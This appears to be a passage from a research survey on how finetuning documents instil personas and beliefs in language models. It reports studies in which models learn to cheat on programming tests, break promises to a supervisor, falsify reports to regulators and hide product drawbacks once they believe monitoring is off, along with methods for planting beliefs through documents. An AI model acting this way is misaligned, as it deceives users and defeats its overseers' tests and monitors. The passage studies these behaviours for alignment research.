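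The second piece of evidence is that models trained on documents about Claude's constitution answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. This gap remained when later finetuning included high-quality answers that followed the constitution, and it also appeared in Claude Opus 4.5. The models had learned about Claude without fully applying the description to themselves, like the amnesiac Brad Pitt who reads about his own illness. Because the gap is in what models say about their beliefs, it is weaker evidence about how they act than the renamed scenario is.

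A trait can spread between characters that don't share a name. In *Story Imprinting*, assistants picked up traits from human characters. The strict version of persona selection doesn't straightforwardly predict this result, because third-person stories about people provide no direct evidence about the Assistant. The model seems to have learned what helpful and friendly characters do and applied it to the Assistant, which is also helpful and friendly. Traits can therefore spread through resemblance, which may help explain why stories about other AI systems improved Claude's behavior.

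*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) measures how far a persona spreads beyond the kind of prompt used in training. When finetuning changed all of a model's layers, the rate at which the persona appeared on familiar prompts often predicted its rate on unfamiliar ones. The relationship was roughly a straight line after both rates were converted to z-scores, their positions on a normal curve:

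z(unfamiliar) = a + b × z(familiar).

If a is −1 and b is 1, a persona that appears in 84% of familiar cases (a z-score of 1) appears in 50% of unfamiliar ones. If b is only 0.5, it appears in 31%. Two models can therefore show a persona equally often on familiar prompts but differ greatly on unfamiliar ones. For an unsafe persona, the slope was steeper when the researchers restricted training to earlier layers than to later ones. On the practical view, whether a persona's aims count as the model's goals depends largely on how much the persona carries over to unfamiliar prompts.

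### Could anything besides the character have goals?

If all of an assistant's aims belong to its character, a developer who gives the character good aims has solved most of the problem. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether all the aims do belong to the character. One extreme possibility is that the model has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant only while that serves them. The opposite extreme is that the model is a neutral engine that runs the character and, like the laws of physics, has no goals.

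They also describe an intermediate case, in which a simple mechanism chooses which character the model plays. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. A developer trains it to answer questions well but to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play a dishonest Alice, or it might play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever someone mentions those Olympics. In the second case neither character lies, because Bob doesn't know about the Olympics, so a developer who checked each character's honesty would miss that the system as a whole deceives users.

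Some evidence counts against strong hidden goals. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as a line from a data file and continued the file. In their experience, post-trained models usually behave like base models in such settings and show no coherent aims. The coin flips are one exception, and another is that Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the subject every time it had to continue a text about making anthrax.

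The experiments on couplings, truth probes and names cannot settle this question, because a character with its own aims would produce the same results as a model with those aims. The answer may also change as training changes. Networks that start with no knowledge of people can learn to pursue goals through reinforcement learning alone, as game-playing programs do, and those goals belong to no character. Marks and colleagues expect that much more reinforcement learning could give language models more room to develop such goals. They had not noticed the persona account becoming less useful during 2025, when developers substantially expanded this kind of training, but this is only their impression.

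## How can a test tell a working concept from a surface association?

A test can distinguish a working concept from a surface association only if the two would produce different results. Asking a model about what it has read rarely does this, because a surface association between wording in the documents and wording in the answers is enough to produce suitable text whenever a prompt resembles the documents. A model with a working concept can also apply what it learned to cases unlike the documents, combine it with new facts, and act differently when those facts change.

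Suppose a model has read that a certain assistant admits its mistakes. Whether it has learned the concept or only a surface association, it will probably call the assistant candid when asked. A better test is to have the model find a faulty formula in its work for a client. If nobody has called the formula a mistake, only the concept should lead the model to speak up. If the client already knows about the fault, a prompt full of words like "error" and "client" should still trigger the association, but a model with the concept should have no reason to admit it.

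A test is more informative when the two hypotheses predict more different results. Each result multiplies the odds by the ratio of its probabilities under the two hypotheses. In an invented example, if a model would pass a quiz 95% of the time with the concept and 90% of the time with the association, a pass multiplies the odds that it has the concept by only about 1.06. If the figures for a test with changed facts are 70% and 10%, a pass multiplies those odds by 7.

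### Wording, tone or belief?

A model might also learn something broader than wording but cruder than a concept, such as a gloomy tone. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to separate these possibilities in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*. They finetuned ten open models on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each training set expressed one of six beliefs: that the speaker is worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the opposite of one of these. The reactions demonstrate beliefs rather than describe them, but the same design would work for descriptive documents.

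The models then chose among six replies, one for each belief, in situations that tested other things, such as how a person copes with or explains a setback. If a model had learned only the wording of the reactions, its choices should have shifted in no particular direction. If it had learned a gloomy tone, it should have chosen the replies for all three negative beliefs more often. Only a model that had learned the belief itself should have favored that belief's reply over those for the other two negative beliefs.

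The trained belief's share of the choices rose from 16.7% to between 31% and 41%, depending on the model. Among replies with the right tone, its share was 46% to 52%, whereas tone alone would predict 33%. The exception was "unlovable", where training increased choices of "worthless" more than choices of "unlovable". The clinicians who checked the replies had also confused these two beliefs most often. Similar wording explained little of the result. In one model, the shift was still 15 percentage points on the third of the questions where the target reply resembled the training text least, relative to the other replies.

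The training also affected behavior on an unrelated task. On factual questions they could answer, models trained on "incapable" reactions said "I don't know" about three to six times as often as models trained on "capable" ones. This is good evidence that the models learned more than wording or tone, but weaker evidence that they learned a belief about themselves, because their judgments about a person who never appeared in the training data shifted by about as much.

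Training models in opposite directions is useful even when the result is negative. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) finetuned two copies of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, each on fewer than 100 short answers about the assistant's favorite sports team. One copy's training answers named teams from the American South, and the other's named teams from coastal states. If the models had connected the teams to a regional identity, the southern copy should have become more conservative and the coastal copy more liberal.

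Terry asked both copies to rate their support for nine causes, parties and policies from 0 to 9. The copies' answers often differed from the original model's, but in similar ways and with no clear partisan direction. For example, both copies supported gun rights more than the original did, but both also supported abortion. A researcher who tested only the southern copy could have taken its support for gun rights as confirmation of the hypothesis.

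The result does not rule out that models can infer politics from regional loyalties. The training sets were tiny, and several Southern states are also coastal, which may have blurred the contrast. The finetuned models also sometimes stopped making sense. When Terry asked the coastal copy to explain a rating on abortion, one answer was "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection". Terry suggests that the copies may have only learned to express opinions, which the original usually declined to do, or that much of the change was noise.

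### Inoculation prompting

The most revealing test of a planted belief so far is whether the belief changes what a model learns next. This test builds on inoculation prompting, in which a developer requests an unwanted behavior during training so that the model won't show it when the request is removed.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, finetuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model picked up both habits. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the finetuned model answered in English but still often used capitals. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model on replies that were playful and brief. When the training prompts asked for brevity, the model still picked up almost all of the playfulness but almost none of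 the brevity.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training does less to change how the model writes in other contexts. The same explanation covers emergent misalignment, which almost disappeared when the training prompts called the assistant malicious. The meaning of the instruction matters, since a similarly worded prompt that did not mention the flaw in the code did not prevent the misalignment.

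Some evidence also suggests that a model can draw a prompt's meaning from earlier training. Tan and colleagues taught a small Qwen model that Bob speaks Spanish and Alice writes in capitals, then trained it on capitalized Spanish. Adding "You are Bob" to the training prompts worked about as well as an explicit instruction about Spanish, but adding "You are Alice" worked much less well than an explicit instruction about capitals.

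### A belief that passed its tests

If a learned association can give an inoculation prompt its meaning, documents might be able to replace the prompt. Developers could then protect a model in advance against training they don't control. Jose and Stastny (2026) tested this in *Shallow Beliefs*. They wrote roughly 56,000 documents (around 200 million tokens) that describe reward hacking as compatible with good conduct because it helps developers find and fix flaws in their tests. They then finetuned Llama 3.3 70B on these documents mixed with ordinary web text.

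The model adopted the belief by the usual standards. It passed direct, indirect and adversarial tests much like those Slocum and colleagues had used for planted facts. Jose and Stastny also showed the model examples of the cheating it would later learn. It judged them more favorably than the original Llama did, whether the researchers presented the work as its own or another model's.

Jose and Stastny then trained the models with reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems. They had altered the tests so that a correct program would fail, and the prompt described two ways to cheat, including ending the program before the tests could run. Models that learned to cheat eventually did so almost every time. The researchers then measured broader misalignment by averaging ten scores, where higher is worse. Eight came from automated audits and two from scenarios in which the model could blackmail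 someone or frame a colleague.

Models trained on the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 in four training runs, and models trained without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36 in five runs. If the documents made no difference, the four highest of the nine scores would all belong to the document group less than 1% of the time. When the researchers put a similar message in the training prompt instead of using the documents, the models cheated but scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

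Part of the difference existed before reinforcement learning, because the documents alone had raised the score in the blackmail scenario from almost 0 to about 0.9. Jose and Stastny are not sure why. Without that scenario, the score rose during reinforcement learning from 0.298 to 0.432 in the models trained on the documents and from 0.265 to 0.298 in the others. When the researchers repaired the problems so that cheating was impossible, the models trained on the documents reached only 0.334, so most of their increase depended on learning to cheat.

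In Sutradhar and Roger's experiments, beliefs planted through documents withstood pushback better than beliefs supplied in a prompt, so the planted belief was not generally weak. Yet here the prompt influenced later training and the documents didn't. Resisting argument and influencing later training are evidently different properties, so a test of one can't replace a test of the other.

### Why did the documents fail?

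Jose and Stastny attribute this result to an association the model already had, which the documents had to override. Pretraining presumably linked reward hacking with untrustworthy AI, using far more text than the documents supplied. The documents may have strengthened this link by often discussing the two subjects together. The belief changed what the model said about cheating, but learning to cheat still activated the old association.

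As a positive control, the researchers wrote roughly 19,000 other documents to check that documents could influence the same reinforcement learning at all. These described reward-hacking AI systems as consequentialists, which judge actions by their results. The original model had no strong link between reward hacking and consequentialism. After training on the documents and learning to hack its rewards, the model gave consequentialist reasons for its moral choices much more often. Neither the documents nor the reward hacking had this effect alone.

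This control shows that documents can influence what this kind of training teaches. It does not show that the model had a working concept, because an association between cheating and consequentialism would be enough to produce the result. One difference from the main experiment is that the control's documents had to make a trait appear, whereas the inoculation documents had to prevent one from appearing.

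Another possible explanation is that the documents described different conduct from what the model did in training. One published sample praises AI systems that find loopholes and tell their developers about them rather than exploiting them silently. In reinforcement learning, the model simply cheated, and even if it understood the documents perfectly, it might have concluded that this was the bad kind of hacking. The model's favorable view of its own cheating counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out. Jose and Stastny acknowledge that documents about the specific cheats might have worked better.

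They also tested only one model in one training environment, with LoRA and far less text than a developer might use. The result is strong evidence that passing belief tests doesn't guarantee the expected effect on later training, but weak evidence about whether better documents could produce that effect. In a related result, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* found that a few conflicting demonstrations changed a model's choices but not its stated support for the Charter.

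### Changing beliefs to reveal an aim

Researchers can also use planted beliefs to find out what a model is trying to achieve. A model that writes good code may be trying to serve the user or to score well with the grader, the automated process that evaluates its work. As long as the grader rewards what users want, both aims lead to the same code. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI (2026) distinguished these aims in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what models believed about the grader.

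Changing one belief was not enough to show what a model was trying to do. In an early trial, the researchers took a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership and finetuned it on documents about a fictional European law that favored list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python. The model started to write comprehensions. In its reasoning, it had inferred that OpenAI's leadership must want its code to comply with the law, so it could still have been trying to please them rather than to obey the law for its own sake. Similarly, a model that learns what a grader rewards might assume that users want the same thing.

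The researchers therefore planted two opposing beliefs at once. One copy of a model learned that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and a second copy learned the reverse. The measure compares how often the two copies write comprehensions:

gap = logit(rate when the grader prefers them) − logit(rate when users prefer them),

where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The documents discuss the same people and coding styles in both conditions, and they describe preferences without showing any model act on them. Exposure to the vocabulary or imitation of an AI in the documents therefore can't easily explain a gap.

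To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right target every time. On three other sets of tasks, it did not show the user-pleasing model favoring users over the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that model, which is plausible because other checks showed that it had learned its aim less firmly than the other two.

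They then applied the method to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model, which are versions saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run. This run had no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, but can't finish its task without that tool. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse | Gap in log-odds |
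|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | About 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | About 4.2 |

So the late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader would reward. The honesty documents described situations much like the promise test, so this result is not strong evidence that the effect transfers to different situations. But the gap was also much larger for the late checkpoint than for the early one in a second scenario, where the model could falsify reports to regulators.

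The coding-style results go further, because documents about preferences changed how the models wrote ordinary programs. Gaps in the grader's favor generally grew during the training run, while gaps between other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed less. This counts against the simple explanation that later checkpoints respond more to every planted belief. Højmark and colleagues also considered whether the late checkpoint absorbed the documents better or had more chances to recall them during longer reasoning, but found that neither adequately explained the growth.

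These experiments support the working-concept hypothesis for beliefs about graders, because the model combines a new fact with an aim it already has, and its action changes when the fact changes. The experiments don't show that documents can supply the aim. In the o3 run, the aim apparently came from reinforcement learning, and the documents only contained information about how to pursue it.

### Beliefs about being watched

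A model that hides an aim might behave well in any test it recognizes. In *Propensities Please*, Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026) tried to expose such aims by training models on documents that made them more likely to believe a claim that oversight was missing. None of the 13 open models they first tried reliably hid its behavior, so they gave two models hidden aims through prompts and used a third that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had finetuned to seek reward.

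In one test, Kimi K2.6 had the hidden aim of making as many sales as possible. A memo in the prompt said that monitoring was switched off. The model often suspected a trap, and it hid a product's drawbacks from the customer only 11% of the time. After training on documents that supported the memo, it hid them 90% of the time. The training changed its behavior little when it believed monitoring was active. In another set of tests, documents that supported one explanation for missing oversight had little effect when the prompt gave a different one, so the training had not simply made the model behave worse.

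Another result is harder to interpret. DeepSeek V3.1 had the hidden aim of passing programming tests, and the prompt reported that the monitor was out of order. After the document training, the share of responses that accepted this report rose from 48% to 84%, and cheating rose from 16% to 58%. But cheating also rose among the responses that accepted the report, from 33% to 67%. If the documents had changed only how often the model believed the report, overall cheating should have risen to about

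0.84 × 33% = 28%.

Something else must explain the remaining 30 points. The model may have believed the report more firmly, or the documents may have made it more willing to cheat. The model never cheated in 100 attempts with the monitor active, which favors the first explanation. But in a similar test with Kimi, cheating under active monitoring rose from 3% to 32%, so the training in that test changed more than the intended belief.

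### A sequence of tests

A hypothetical example, with invented results, shows how a developer could combine these methods. It uses the earlier case of an assistant that discovers it has counted some refunds twice in a client's accounts. The developer has finetuned this assistant on documents about an assistant that tells clients about its own errors because clients make decisions based on its work. The developer has also kept a copy of the original model and trained a contrast copy on documents with similar vocabulary, in which the assistant corrects its errors without telling clients.

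| Test | Hypothetical result | Explanation it removes | Explanation that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask what the assistant does after an error | 96% correct, against 10% for the original | The model learned nothing from the documents | It repeats their wording |
| Let the model find the refund error, with none of the documents' key terms in the prompt | It tells the client 60% of the time, against 20% for the original | It only repeats their wording | Any documents about errors would have this effect |
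| Give the contrast copy the same accounts | It tells the client 18% of the time | Any documents about errors would have this effect | The model volunteers more information about everything |
| Add that the client already knows about the error | The trained model mentions it 12% of the time | The model volunteers more information about everything | It follows a fixed routine for unreported errors |
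| Add that the client reads only the first line of the accounts | It puts the warning there 48% of the time, against 3% without this fact | It follows a fixed routine | It expects a grader to reward disclosure |
| Teach two copies opposite beliefs about whether graders or clients want disclosure | They tell the client 54% and 57% of the time | It expects a grader to reward disclosure | It discloses errors only when playing this assistant |

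The contrast copy is essential. If it had also told the client 55% of the time, most of the apparent success would have been due to merely reading about errors. OpenAI saw a similar effect when documents about misaligned AI improved its models' conduct.

The fourth and fifth tests put the new fact in the prompt because models often fail to combine two facts learned separately in training. The sixth instills beliefs through training instead, because Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes treated a grader's preference stated in the prompt as a trap, and then chose what they predicted an evaluator would want to see.

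The developer could test the last explanation in the table by changing the assistant's name and role, since good conduct can weaken when a model plays a different character. If the disclosure rate stayed near 60%, that would be good evidence that the model has a concept that guides its actions across characters.

Even then, the developer would not know how the model would behave after more training. Suppose the developer next rewards all the copies for closing accounts quickly, and disclosure falls to 23% in the trained model and 19% in the original. The earlier results would still correctly describe the model at the time of the test, but the concept would have had little effect on its later behavior. More training can also reveal an influence that was hidden before. The documents about Ducky had no visible effect on the second trait until the model was finetuned on the first, so a developer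 who tested only the document-trained model would have missed their influence.

Failures need to be interpreted as carefully as successes. Højmark and colleagues found that models could often state a planted belief accurately when asked but did not reliably recall it during more complex tasks. If the assistant had corrected the refunds without telling the client, it might have lacked the concept or failed to retrieve it. To help tell which, the developer could repeat the test with the description in the prompt. If the assistant then told the client, it had probably failed to retrieve the description before. If it still said nothing, the problem would more likely be how it applies the description or some stronger aim.
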